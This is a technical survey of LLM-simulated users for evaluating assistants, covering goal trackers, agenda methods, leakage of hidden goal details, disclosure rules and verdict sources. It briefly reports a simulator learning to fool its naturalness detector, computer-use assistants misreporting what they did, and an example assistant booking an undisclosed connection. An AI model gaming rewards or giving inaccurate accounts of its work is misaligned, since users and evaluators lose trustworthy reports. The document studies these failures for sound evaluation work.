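To keep the simulated user on its goal, Mehri and colleagues maintain a written record of its progress. One model splits the private goal into elements. After every turn, another model updates the status of each element, and the simulated user receives the updated list before writing its next message.

The statuses depend on the type of element. Objectives and requirements start as *incomplete* and become *complete* when the user achieves them. They become *attempted* if the user has done enough but something outside the user's control prevents success. Preferences start as *misaligned* and become *aligned* once the user expresses them. Facts about the user and rules of conduct start as aligned and become permanently misaligned after a single breach.

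Suppose the traveller opens with "I need to move my flight", and the assistant asks for the booking reference and the new day. At turn 2 the traveller gives the reference and asks to arrive before noon on Tuesday. The assistant offers a flight that lands at 11:15 for $120 more. At turn 3 the traveller refuses, because that exceeds the $100 limit, and asks for an aisle seat. The assistant finds a direct flight that lands at 9:40 for $80 more, with an aisle seat. At turn 4 the traveller accepts and asks for confirmation by email. The assistant changes the booking but says it cannot send emails.

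| Goal element | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | After turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the flight | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Complete |
| Arrive before noon on Tuesday | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Complete |
| Pay at most $100 more | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Complete |
| Receive a written confirmation | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Attempted |
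| Keep an aisle seat | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Avoid a connection | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Be curt if asked for a detail twice | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |

The list helps most at turn 3, when a cooperative model might accept the $120 flight. At turn 4, it separates the user's performance from the assistant's. Mehri and colleagues count "attempted" as a success for the simulated user, since the traveller asked for the confirmation, but the assistant still fails that element in the verdict. The private goal also has no stopping rule for an assistant that cannot send the email, so the writer needs to add one.

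Both offers were direct flights, so a real traveller would have had no reason to mention connections. But the row for the connection preference stays marked as misaligned, which could push the simulated user to mention it anyway. A builder could avoid this by adding a "not yet relevant" status.

Ten people tracked 30 conversations by hand and agreed with the automatic statuses 85.7% of the time. Agreement was lowest for rules of conduct, at 72.7%. Showing the list to the simulated user raised average goal-keeping by up to 5.4 points on τ-bench, but on a harder set of 150 goals, one model fell from 83.0% to 73.9%. Fine-tuning small models on tracked conversations, followed by reinforcement learning with the statuses as rewards, worked better, with gains of up to 14.1 points.

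### An agenda the model can only edit

*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of these mixed results to having a model rewrite the whole list as free text, which lets it make new mistakes at every turn. It returns to Schatzmann and colleagues' agenda, the stack of things to say. A language model can change the stack only through four operations, and a separate call to the model then writes the message.

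The traveller's stack starts with "move the flight". When the assistant asks for the booking reference, PUSH puts "give the reference" on top, and POP removes it once the traveller answers. If the assistant reports that no flight meets the limits, MODIFY changes "move the flight" to "keep the old ticket". If the assistant only says it is searching, WAIT leaves the stack unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues tested ARGUS on the shop tasks of *𝜏³-Bench*. Its simulated users broke a constraint in 21.7% of cases, compared with 44.8% for plain prompting and 39.3% for Mehri and colleagues' tracker. They left part of the goal undone in 10.6% of cases, compared with 18.5% for plain prompting and 20.9% for the tracker. The tracker did worse than plain prompting on most kinds of error, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Mehri and colleagues measured. Each team ran its own tests and used a model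 as the judge, so the ranking of the two methods is less certain than it appears from these figures.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the simulated user had followed its instructions in conversations where the assistant succeeded. With the other five methods, the user broke them in 48.1% to 60.6% of these conversations, often by giving away information early or giving in when the assistant struggled. With ARGUS, the figure was 33.6%. An end-state check misses these violations because the final database is correct.

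A more faithful simulated user can lower the assistant's score. On the airline tasks with the largest model, ARGUS raised the score for the user's behaviour from 75.1% to 87.0%, while the assistant's success rate fell from 47.2% to 42.4%. ARGUS requires a goal that can be split into definite tasks, and an error in reading that goal at the start carries through the whole conversation.

### Sounding natural and staying on task

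Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0, released in October 2026, to keep the natural style of UserLM without its wandering. They first fine-tuned a model on the user's side of WildChat and then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \cdot \left(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}\right)$$

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its goal word for word, repeats an earlier message or takes on the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of goal elements that the user conveys. Termination rewards the user for ending the conversation after it has conveyed every element and penalises it for ending earlier. Naturalness is 1 if a small detector model classifies the user's messages as a real person's.

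The detector needs frequent retraining. When it was kept fixed, the simulated user learned within 75 training steps to fool it with long messages in short conversations, so Gul and colleagues retrained it every 25 steps. Their experiments with parts of the reward removed show a tension between the naturalness reward and the coverage and termination rewards. Without the naturalness reward, the share of conversations that passed as natural fell from 71.8% to 42.0%. Without the coverage and termination rewards, that share rose to 81.2%, but the user properly ended only 30.3% of its conversations.

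They call a conversation valid if it meets four conditions: it passes the quality check, the user ends it explicitly, coverage is at least 80%, and at least one of three detectors takes the user for a person. By this definition 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier model and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol. The rate falls steeply as goals get longer:

| Goal elements | Coverage | Passes as natural | Valid | Valid among real conversations |
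|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| 3 | 88% | 79% | 50% | 76% |
| 4 | 88% | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| 5 | 85% | 64% | 37% | 82% |
| 7 | 79% | 53% | 13% | 82% |

The share of conversations that are valid is 36.6% at five elements and 12.6% at seven. A builder who discards invalid conversations would therefore need about eight attempts for each usable one at seven elements. Prompted models do no better. GPT-5.6-Luna covered 78% of seven-element goals, almost as much as UserLM-2.0, but none of its conversations were valid because almost none passed as natural.

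The small rise between four and five elements probably comes from the 80% threshold. A user who leaves out one element of four reaches 75% and fails, while a user who leaves out one of five reaches exactly 80% and passes. Real conversations show the same jump. The traveller could likewise leave out one element, such as the $100 limit, and the conversation would still count as "valid". An assistant that then booked a $130 flight would fail for breaking a rule it had no chance to learn.

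The naturalness condition is also lenient, since it requires passing only one of three detectors. The strictest detector, trained to recognise UserLM-2.0, gave its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, against 96.4% for real ones. The average was 25.3% before reinforcement learning, so learning to stay on task made the model somewhat less natural. Gul and colleagues trained and tested it only in plain chat with a single assistant model, so its performance with a customer-service assistant that uses tools is unknown.

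### Choosing a simulated user

When the verdict depends on exact facts, as in the traveller's case, the simulated user has to stay on its goal even if it sounds a little stiff. The best choice is a strong model prompted with an agenda and with quoted examples of the user's style instead of adjectives. The same model should play the user for every assistant in the comparison. Zheng and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter version of ARGUS that scored 85.8% for behaviour on the shop tasks, compared with 73.1% for a plainly prompted model almost 30 times its size, so the method does not require a large model.

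In tests of how an assistant handles vague or untidy requests, the simulated user's messages need to be natural more than complete. UserLM-2.0 suits such tests if the goals have one or two elements and someone checks that the simulated user conveyed whatever the verdict depends on. Gul and colleagues put its cost at $0.11 per 100 valid conversations, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol, which fails the naturalness test in most conversations. A company with a few thousand recorded conversations from its own service can label them with goals and train a simulated user on them, as Sekulić and colleagues did.

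Some tests need the simulated user to make a particular move at a particular moment, such as correcting the assistant after its first mistake. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, trained a simulated user that takes a separate instruction for each turn, for instance to supply a detail, correct an error or accept the answer. It made the requested kind of move 86.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o given the same instructions. Errors add up over several turns, and it got every turn right in only 58% of longer tests. A script that inserts fixed text is still safer when the verdict depends on the user changing their mind.

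## Controlling what the simulated user gives away

A simulated user can pursue its goal faithfully and still spoil the test by telling the assistant too much. An assistant that helps the traveller move a flight should have to find out about the noon deadline, the $100 limit and the other goal elements. Leakage spares it that work, and it takes four forms:

| Form of leakage | What the traveller might write |
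|---|---|
| Naming the answer | "Put me on the flight that lands at 9:40." |
| Volunteering goal elements | "I need to move my flight, and I can't pay more than $100 extra." |
| Hinting through a reaction | After the offer of an evening flight: "No, I was hoping for a morning one with an aisle seat." |
| Knowing too much | "My fare allows one change, so just charge me the difference." |

Fixing one kind of leak often doesn't fix the others. For example, deleting flight times from the traveller's messages doesn't stop those messages from revealing the price limit.

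### When the simulated user knows the answer

Researchers who test conversational recommenders, assistants that ask about a person's tastes and then suggest a film or a product, early on met the crudest form of a simulated user giving away too much. An easy way to score a recommender is to pick a target item in advance and count a success when the assistant suggests it. In iEvaLM, an evaluation method from 2023, the simulated user is given the target, so it can name the film it is looking for, which a real person usually can't do. Zhu, Huang and Sang examined the weaknesses of simulated users in this field in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (2024), and *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024) includes avoiding answer leakage among its guidelines.

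A simulated user that has a list of films a person liked may also repeat titles from the list, possibly including the target, as Nair, Wu and Wang (2026) point out in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*.

In customer service, the usual problem is a simulated user who supplies details before the assistant asks for them.

### Early disclosure in 375 customer-service tasks

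*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how often simulated users break their instructions and how this affects the assistant's score. It used 375 tasks from Sierra's benchmarks: 114 in telecom, 114 in retail, 50 in airline and 97 in banking. GPT-5.5 was always the assistant, and seven models each played the user once in every task.

The instructions included the sentence "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it." For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the user's instructions into four to eight pass-or-fail criteria and had to quote the words each one came from. GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed the criteria. The 2,141 criteria cover four kinds of failure: disclosing something too early, departing from the goal, inventing facts, and withholding something the assistant asked for. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played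 the user.

The user's fidelity score is the share of conversations in which it passes every criterion:

$$F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(p_{i1} \times p_{i2} \times \dots \times p_{im_i}\right)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is 1 if the user passes criterion $j$ in conversation $i$ and 0 if it fails, $m_i$ is the number of criteria that apply to that conversation, and $N$ is the number of conversations. Because the formula multiplies the results, a user that passes five of six criteria scores 0 for that conversation.

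| Model playing the user | Assistant's average reward | User's fidelity | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | $0.025 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | $0.014 |

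The same assistant's reward varied by 15.2 points depending on which model played the user. But a high reward did not indicate a good simulated user. The assistant did almost as well with Qwen3.6-35B as with Gemini 3.5 Flash, although Qwen broke its instructions in far more conversations. The simulated user broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the conversations in which the assistant succeeded.

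Early disclosure was the most common failure, with 480 cases. In one telecom task, the simulated user opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," although the assistant was supposed to ask for the name and number.

Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without each kind of failure, separately for each user model and domain, to see how it affected the reward. The simulated user departed from its goal less often, in 134 cases, but the assistant's success rate was 51.5 points lower when it did. When the user disclosed information early, the success rate was only 4.3 points lower on average, and in the median comparison it was 3.3 points higher.

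In successful conversations, the assistant made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user disclosed too much, and the direction was the same for all seven user models. Early disclosure was not randomly assigned, so part of the difference may come from tasks that both invite it and need fewer steps. Still, the direction is consistent with the user doing some of the assistant's work.

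The fidelity score also has weaknesses. The same model wrote and applied the criteria, and only one author checked its work, reading ten tasks and 50 further criteria or judgments. In telecom, where a program can check whether the simulated user took the required actions, 54 of 658 conversations lacked one. The grader passed 23 of those 54 on every criterion, so the true number of violations may be higher than reported.

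### Why the success score misses it

An end-state check gives the same result for the traveller's new booking whether the assistant asked about the price limit or read it in the opening message.

A capable assistant makes the leak even harder to see. Suppose one assistant asks about price before booking and another books the first flight it finds. If the traveller waits to be asked about the price limit, the first passes and the second usually fails, but if the traveller announces it, both can pass with the same score. Jain and Sandhu used a single strong assistant that would probably have asked for most of the details anyway, so the small effect they found on reward is poor evidence of how much leakage helps a weaker one.

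Assistants also often fail to ask for missing information. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave seven models requests with essential information removed, and no model asked a question in more than 10.8% of cases. A simulated user that volunteers the missing information would hide this weakness.

### Hints and borrowed knowledge

A simulated user can reveal more by rejecting a bad guess than by answering a good question. In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a recommender has up to five turns to find a target among 300 candidates. When it suggests the wrong item, the simulated user's prompt supplies features of the right one and asks for a polite refusal, so the refusal can reveal those features.

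Real customers also give reasons when they refuse, so the writer has to decide how much a refusal may reveal. If the assistant offers the traveller a flight for $120 more and the reply is "that's too expensive", the assistant learns that the limit is lower. "I can't go over $100" reveals the exact limit, which is arguably a fair response to the offer. "That's too expensive, and I'd want an aisle seat" also reveals a seat preference unrelated to the offer.

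Excess knowledge is harder to control, because a model can't forget what it learned in training. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated schoolchildren that teachers practise on. Each child has a profile with set misconceptions, for example about subtraction. The researchers analysed 130 conversations chosen because the child had broken its profile at least once, so their figures describe the kinds of violation, not how often violations occur. In the subtraction lesson, 66.9% of the violations were knowledge or methods the child should not have had. Another 12.4% showed too much self-awareness, such as noticing the misconception it was supposed to hold.

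Xu and colleagues then replayed the moments when a simulated child had known more than its profile allowed. GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original subtraction lessons, broke the profile again 61.7% of the time when it received only the teacher's last question. With the earlier conversation included, it did so 70.0% to 90.0% of the time, depending on how they presented it. A builder who tests a simulated user with isolated questions will therefore probably underestimate the problem. More reasoning did not help GPT-5.5, which did slightly worse in conversation at high reasoning effort than with none.

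A simulated user may deny knowing something that still influences its answers, so asking it what it knows is no safeguard. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products. When asked outright, 96 times each, two of the models never claimed to know the product. In a separate experiment with five models, the respondents rated real items and invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than their invented counterparts, even though the prompt said the respondent had never heard of them. The names were not perfectly matched, so some of the gap may come from how they sound.

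Lee and colleagues tested ratings, not conversations, but they suggest that the same thing could happen in tests like τ-bench. In the traveller example, the practical defence is to invent the important rules for the test. If a fictional airline charges a made-up $15 seat fee, the model playing the traveller cannot have seen that fee in training.

### Filters and release rules

The simplest remedy is to search the simulated user's messages for the answer and remove it. Ling and colleagues tell their simulated user never to name the target, then filter every reply. If the target is the film *Joker*, the filter replaces any mention of the title, regardless of capitalization, with "[a movie I like]". Nair and colleagues intervene before the simulated user sees any titles. Another model condenses up to five items from the person's history into a description of taste, so that *The Godfather*, *Goodfellas*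 and *Casino* become a preference for character-driven crime dramas with moral ambiguity.

A filter matches words rather than meaning, so it would catch "$100" in the traveller's opening message but might miss "a hundred dollars", and it would miss the hints in a refusal. It is useful when the answer is a name, but it can't control when the user should reveal a preference.

For that, the user needs rules that tie each goal element to a question. VagueBench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, starts from complete requests that people sent to a commercial assistant and strips information out of them. In one example the assistant sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The simulated user knows that the person wants a few restaurant recommendations near University Avenue, for a business dinner at about $120 a head, preferably with a private room. Five rules govern what it reveals:

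1. A question that matches a hidden element releases that element. The match is by meaning, so "roughly how much do you want to spend?" releases the budget.
2. A question that matches nothing gets an evasive reply, such as "you decide for me".
3. The user never volunteers an element.
4. Each element counts once. If the assistant asks again, the user repeats it or says it has already mentioned it.
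5. A question that matches several elements releases all of them.

Under these rules, the traveller would reveal the noon deadline if asked "When do you need to arrive?" and the price limit if asked "Is there a limit to what you'd pay?" The traveller would answer an irrelevant question about meals by saying they don't mind.

The rules are clear, but in VagueBench one model sees the complete request, decides whether a question matches and writes the reply in a single call. Only its instructions keep it from adding a detail, and the simulated users in UserProxyBench often didn't follow theirs. It would be safer to use one call to select the elements that match the question and a second to write the reply with only those elements in its prompt. The second call could not leak the aisle seat if the first had not selected it.

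Another option is to check each message before sending it. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), a test of coding assistants, has the model that plays the user draft a reply, check it for violations, and rewrite it if it finds any. One such violation is claiming to have run new code, which this simulated user can't do. The simulated user also never sees the correct solution or the tests used for grading, so it can describe the bug in full without giving away the fix.

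### A user that never sees the preferences

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea furthest. It tests whether an assistant can learn a person's preferences from past chats, orders and searches. The benchmark has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. The model that plays the user gets a list of errands but none of the preferences. If the assistant asks about them, the user answers "whatever" or "you decide". The user accepts any suggestion that meets the errand's explicit conditions and otherwise briefly expresses dissatisfaction without giving a reason.

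Some tasks require the assistant to ask a question. For example, a user who can drink strong coffee in the morning but only weak coffee in the afternoon asks for a coffee before a meeting, without saying when the meeting is. The assistant should recall this and ask when it is. The simulated user has that one answer written in advance.

This design stops the simulated user from leaking the preferences themselves, but the user also can't notice when the assistant gets them wrong. A real person who received a strong coffee in the afternoon might complain, while this user doesn't know anything is wrong. It can't correct the assistant or judge the result, so a separate judge has to check the preferences afterwards. The method also works only if the assistant can find the preference somewhere else. The traveller's preference for an aisle seat could be in the record of past bookings, but only the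 traveller knows the $100 limit for this trip.

### A gate that opens by degrees

All of these rules treat a relevant question as enough to get an answer, but in some conversations what people tell also depends on how well the other person treats them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, built a simulated user for testing companion chatbots, which offer emotional company. A chatbot has to make this simulated user willing to talk, whereas it can score well with an ordinary one by asking many questions.

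The gate has five levels: 0 for the opening, 1 for a relevant question or a natural continuation, 2 for feeling heard, 3 for feeling safe and 4 for deep trust. At levels 0 and 1 the user may mention surface facts. Levels 2 and 3 also allow feelings, and level 4 allows the most vulnerable material. After each message from the chatbot, its behaviour falls into one of eight classes, which set the new level:

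| What the chatbot's message does | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| Makes the user feel heard | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Makes the user feel safe | Rises to 3, but only from 2 |
| Earns deep trust | Rises to 4, but only from 3 |
| Keeps up the good work | No change |
| Gives a bland reply | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
| Rushes into advice | No change, but an unbroken run of good replies ends |
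| Touches a sore point | Falls by one |
| Judges or lectures | Falls by one |

Suppose a chatbot names the user's feeling accurately, raising the level from 0 to 2. After another exchange like this, the level reaches 3. If the chatbot then lectures, the level drops to 2 and the user becomes guarded about the subject that was coming up. The chatbot must now restore safety and then earn trust before the user may share anything from the deepest layer. Reaching a level permits disclosure but doesn't require it. Oddly, a bland reply at level 3 lowers the level further than a lecture does, to 1, but doesn't make the user guarded.

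Liu and colleagues trained models to behave this way on real conversations and on synthetic ones that followed the gate. They then compared how deeply the same user opened up to a good chatbot and to one that kept touching sore points. On their scale, 0 means that the chatbot's behaviour made no difference, and 1 means that every user shared more than surface facts with the good chatbot and none did with the other. A model trained only on synthetic conversations scored 0.61, while one trained only on real conversations scored 0.08. The second model learned little about gating, probably because good chatbots were rare in the real conversations (only 2.28% in a rating exercise).

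The team then had 12 chatbots talk to 100 users in each of seven versions of the simulation. Rerunning the original version with a new random seed moved no chatbot more than one place in the ranking. When they removed each user's gate information from the training data, at least one chatbot moved three places, although no chatbot's score changed detectably. When they replaced the trained user with a prompted GPT-5.1, no chatbot moved more than two places, but every chatbot's score rose, by 0.521 points. An evaluator who looked only at the ranking would have missed that increase, and the new scores could not have been compared with any earlier ones.

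Model size also affected the ranking. A 35-billion-parameter model trained with the full gate information had a rank correlation of 0.853 with the original, compared with 0.993 for a 122-billion-parameter version. These figures measure agreement with an earlier simulation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that the scores match how people feel about the chatbots.

### Users who give away too little

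Real people's disclosures did not follow the gate very closely either. In 999 real conversations, Liu and colleagues found that deep material appeared more often after a gate had opened, but the gate did not reliably predict how much a person would eventually reveal. They note that people can be less inhibited with an AI than a gated simulated user is. Some people will tell a chatbot their troubles in the first message.

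Customers also volunteer information. A traveller with a meeting at one o'clock, for example, is quite likely to mention it at once. Zhang and colleagues analysed 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information, but a large share included it. Simulated users should therefore volunteer some information, though *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* found that models volunteer more than people do.

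A simulated user who reveals nothing without an exact question tests something closer to the assistant's skill at interrogation. The assistant does best by working through a checklist of time, price, seat, connections and paperwork, and VagueBench's fifth rule lets it send the whole list in one message. Most customers would find that tiresome. VagueBench's simulated user is also unrealistically cooperative because it never gives half an answer or refuses to elaborate, so Zhang and colleagues consider their results an upper bound.

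VagueBench also contains complete requests, so it can be used to check whether a model asks unnecessary questions. A prompt that encouraged Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions raised its rate of asking from 2.0% to 47.2% on the vaguest requests, and from 1.6% to 42.8% on requests that already contained everything. The prompt mostly made the model ask more often regardless of need, but it would have looked like a clear improvement if every simulated user had withheld information.

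It therefore makes sense to give each part of the goal its own rule for when the simulated user reveals it, based on real conversations where possible. The traveller might mention Tuesday and the deadline in the first or second message, the price limit when the assistant names a price, and the aisle seat when seats come up. A few travellers in the set should state everything at the start, and an assistant that questions them anyway should lose marks.

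### Measuring leakage

Once the rules exist, an evaluator can count how often the user breaks them. The simplest measure is the share of goal elements that the user volunteers:

$$L = \frac{\text{goal elements volunteered}}{\text{goal elements hidden at the start}}$$

The conversation used earlier to show how a tracker follows the traveller's progress makes a good test case. Under the strict rule that the user waits for a question or a relevant offer, its five elements come out as follows:

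| Goal element | How the assistant learned of it | Volunteered? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive before noon on Tuesday | It asked for the new day, and the traveller added the deadline | Yes |
| Pay at most $100 more | It offered a flight for $120 more, and the traveller refused | No |
| Keep an aisle seat | The traveller added it to the refusal | Yes |
| Avoid a connection | It never learned of it | No |
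| Receive a written confirmation | The traveller asked for an email when accepting the flight | Yes |

The traveller volunteered three of the five elements, so $L = 3/5 = 0.6$. UserProxyBench's all-or-nothing score would fail both this user and one that volunteered only a single element, so the two measures are useful together. The deadline is a borderline case because the assistant did ask about the day, and an evaluator has to decide how to treat such cases before counting.

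A rate of 0.6 isn't necessarily a fault. Customers who want an email confirmation normally ask for one, and if the release rules allow that, the rate falls to 0.4. A low rate can also mislead. The connection preference doesn't count as a leak, but only because nobody mentioned it. The evaluator should therefore report separately how many elements the assistant drew out and how many never came up. UserLM-2.0's coverage score can't replace these counts, since it credits the user for conveying an element whether or not the assistant asked about it.

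Models can do much of the counting of disclosures. Two people and a model marked which hidden elements were disclosed in each of 50 VagueBench replies. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.84 between the two people, and 0.80 and 0.79 between the model and each person. Deciding whether the assistant earned a disclosure is harder when this depends on the assistant's manner. Liu and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.427 for labels of the chatbot's behaviour at each turn. For the traveller, it is much easier to decide whether the assistant asked about price, but a person should still check a sample.

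The evaluator can also remove the user after the first message to measure how much a leak in that message helps the assistant. The assistant then has to finish the task without further replies. If it succeeds nearly as often as in the full conversation, the rest of the conversation tested very little. The instructions must tell the assistant to proceed without answers, or a careful one will fail because it is waiting for a reply.

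To write opening messages for 500 coding problems, King and Flanigan had a model turn the title of each bug report into a short request. They then used a second prompt to remove any detail that would let an assistant skip the conversation. They reviewed every opening by hand and had to change 13% of them.

The results suggest that the missing details matter and that some tasks need little conversation. With GPT-5-mini, a standard coding assistant exchanged 2.1 turns per task and solved 34.3% of the problems. A version told to list what it didn't know and ask about it exchanged 8.4 turns and solved 58.8%. The standard assistant could work out a lot by reading the code, so success without a user doesn't prove leakage.

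The removal test therefore needs a comparison. For the traveller, the evaluator would run it with "I need to move my flight" and again with the opening that the simulated user wrote. If the assistant books correctly in 10% of runs after the bare request and in 60% after the fuller one, the added details account for the 50-point difference. Leaks in later messages need the same comparison, with the user removed after the second or third turn instead of the first.

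## Who should give the verdict

When the traveller's conversation ends, the simulated user, a separate judge or an end-state check can give the verdict. Each uses different evidence, so their verdicts on the same conversation can differ even without any error in reasoning.

### One conversation, three verdicts

Suppose the traveller has asked to arrive on Tuesday before noon, in an aisle seat, for at most $100 more than the original booking. The assistant finds a direct flight that meets all of this, but books a trip with a change of planes. The trip arrives at 11:30 and costs $80 more than the original booking, with aisle seats on both legs. The assistant writes, "Your flight is moved. You arrive at 11:30 on Tuesday, in an aisle seat, for $80 more." The airline's system then emails an accurate itinerary. The simulated user gets a notice that the email has arrived, but not its text.

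| Who gives the verdict | Evidence of the connection | Verdict on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated user | None, because the assistant never mentions it | Met |
| A separate judge with only the messages | None | Met, or "cannot tell" if the judge has that option |
| A separate judge that also has the tool results | A direct flight in the search results and two legs in the booking | Not met |
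| An end-state check | Two legs where the correct booking has one | Not met |

The goal was not met, because a suitable direct flight was available and the traveller never agreed to a connection. A real traveller would probably have opened the email and found the second leg, so even a person's verdict could depend on whether they were asked before or after reading it.

The end-state check can also be wrong. Suppose instead that every direct flight costs $150 more, and the traveller agrees to change planes. Booking the connecting flight is now correct, and both the simulated user and the judge can see why. The end-state check fails this booking if its list of valid bookings has only direct flights. If the list includes the connecting flight, the check would also pass an assistant that booked it without asking, because the database doesn't record the traveller's consent.

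### Satisfaction and goal attainment

The traveller with the undisclosed connection is satisfied even though the assistant has not met the goal. An assistant can also disappoint a traveller by correctly explaining that no flight fits the limits.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured how closely satisfaction ratings match task success on the shop and airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*. Three people, working blind and independently, rated 150 conversations. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying (5 or more out of 7), 57.5% had failed the benchmark's check, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a high rating gave no information about success. Ratings of respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and willingness to return were just as unrelated to the result.

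Two things weaken this finding a little. The raters were reading conversations with simulated customers, so they had no stake in the outcome, and some of the failures may have been good service that the answer key marked wrong. Among conversations that a model rated as satisfying, 62.1% had failed in the airline tasks and 24.1% in the shop tasks, and the airline tasks are the ones where Cao found ambiguous rules. But faulty keys can't explain the whole gap between satisfaction and success. Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at mathematics tutoring conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected with real people, and found that 38.7% of those that people rated 8 or more out of 10 had ended in a wrong answer.

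A similar gap appears when a simulated user does the rating. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests assistants that operate a computer, and compares task completion with the simulated user's rating of the result. Some failed tasks got good ratings because the assistant misreported what it had done. In another case, an assistant's menu met three of four checklist items but left choices open (pork chops or steak, bacon or sausage). The simulated user, whose profile described a practical person, gave it 2 out of 5 and complained about the list of options.

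Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since people stop using a service that annoys them. But an evaluation should label it as satisfaction and never present a result like "the assistant satisfied 80% of users" as a success rate.

### When the simulated user judges

The best argument for letting the simulated user judge is that, for some goals, nothing else shows whether the assistant met them. If a person wants someone to listen, no database records whether the assistant did. The simulated user is also already part of the conversation, so it can react to each message as it arrives instead of reconstructing the conversation afterwards.

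Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, built a test of emotional support on this idea. The "sentient agent" is a simulated user that keeps a running score of its character's mood. It has a persona, a background event, an open goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise for something the person did. It also has rules, written in advance, for how the character reacts to different kinds of reply. Each turn takes two steps:

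$$(e_t, h_t^{\text{emo}}) = f_{\text{emo}}(S, c_{t-1}, e_{t-1})$$

$$(a_t, h_t^{\text{reply}}) = f_{\text{reply}}(S, c_{t-1}, e_t, h_t^{\text{emo}})$$

Here $S$ is the character, $c_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, $e_t$ is the emotion score and $a_t$ is the next message. The two $h$ terms are inner thoughts that the model writes and the assistant does not see. Suppose a person describes a quarrel with a colleague and secretly wants praise for staying calm. The assistant answers with five tips on handling conflict. In the first step, the model lowers the score, perhaps from 50 to 42, and writes that the person has already handled the conflict. In the second, it writes a cooler reply. If the assistant then praises the person's restraint, the score rises. The score after the last turn, $e_T$, is the verdict.

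The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored an average of 79.9 over 100 scenarios, and the August 2024 version scored 31.8. To validate the scores, Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that, across ten assistants, they correlate at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire from counselling research about how understood and respected a client feels. They also correlate at 0.79 with ratings of empathy in the dialogue.

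These correlations are much weaker evidence than they look, because DeepSeek-V3, not a person, gave both sets of ratings. It was also the default model for the simulated user. For the questionnaire, it rated the simulated user's inner thoughts, which the same model had written while setting the emotion score. One would expect a high correlation from a model that is consistent with itself.

The human check is more informative. Four people read 100 dialogue contexts with the same information as the model, and predicted whether the user's mood should rise or fall. The model agreed with them 85.3% of the time on average, more often than they agreed with one another (78.5%). So the model is reasonably good at judging the direction of a single change in mood. The check doesn't test the size of the changes or the final score, which depends heavily on which model plays the user. When GPT-4o replaced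 DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user, the average score over all assistants rose from 46.5 to 64.8. GPT-4o gave credit for reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", which DeepSeek-V3 marked down. Different user models ranked the assistants fairly similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.84, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it.

In an earlier system, *IQA-EVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the same model talks to the assistant and later rates it. The model first plays a person who has to answer a multiple-choice question and can ask the assistant for help, one sub-question at a time. Once it has chosen an answer, the model gets the conversation back and rates the assistant's helpfulness and fluency from 1 to 5. The rating prompt also contains the correct answer, which a real user would not have.

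Li, Li and colleagues compared these ratings with those from an earlier study, in which 331 people had 3,641 conversations with three assistants from the GPT-3 era. GPT-3.5's helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with people's when it rated its own conversations, but only 0.31 when it rated the conversations people had had. For fluency, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.42. The lower figures are a better test of a judge because the model and the people rated the same conversations. The higher figures compare ratings of different conversations, so they may mostly show that both the model and the people could tell a good assistant from a bad one.

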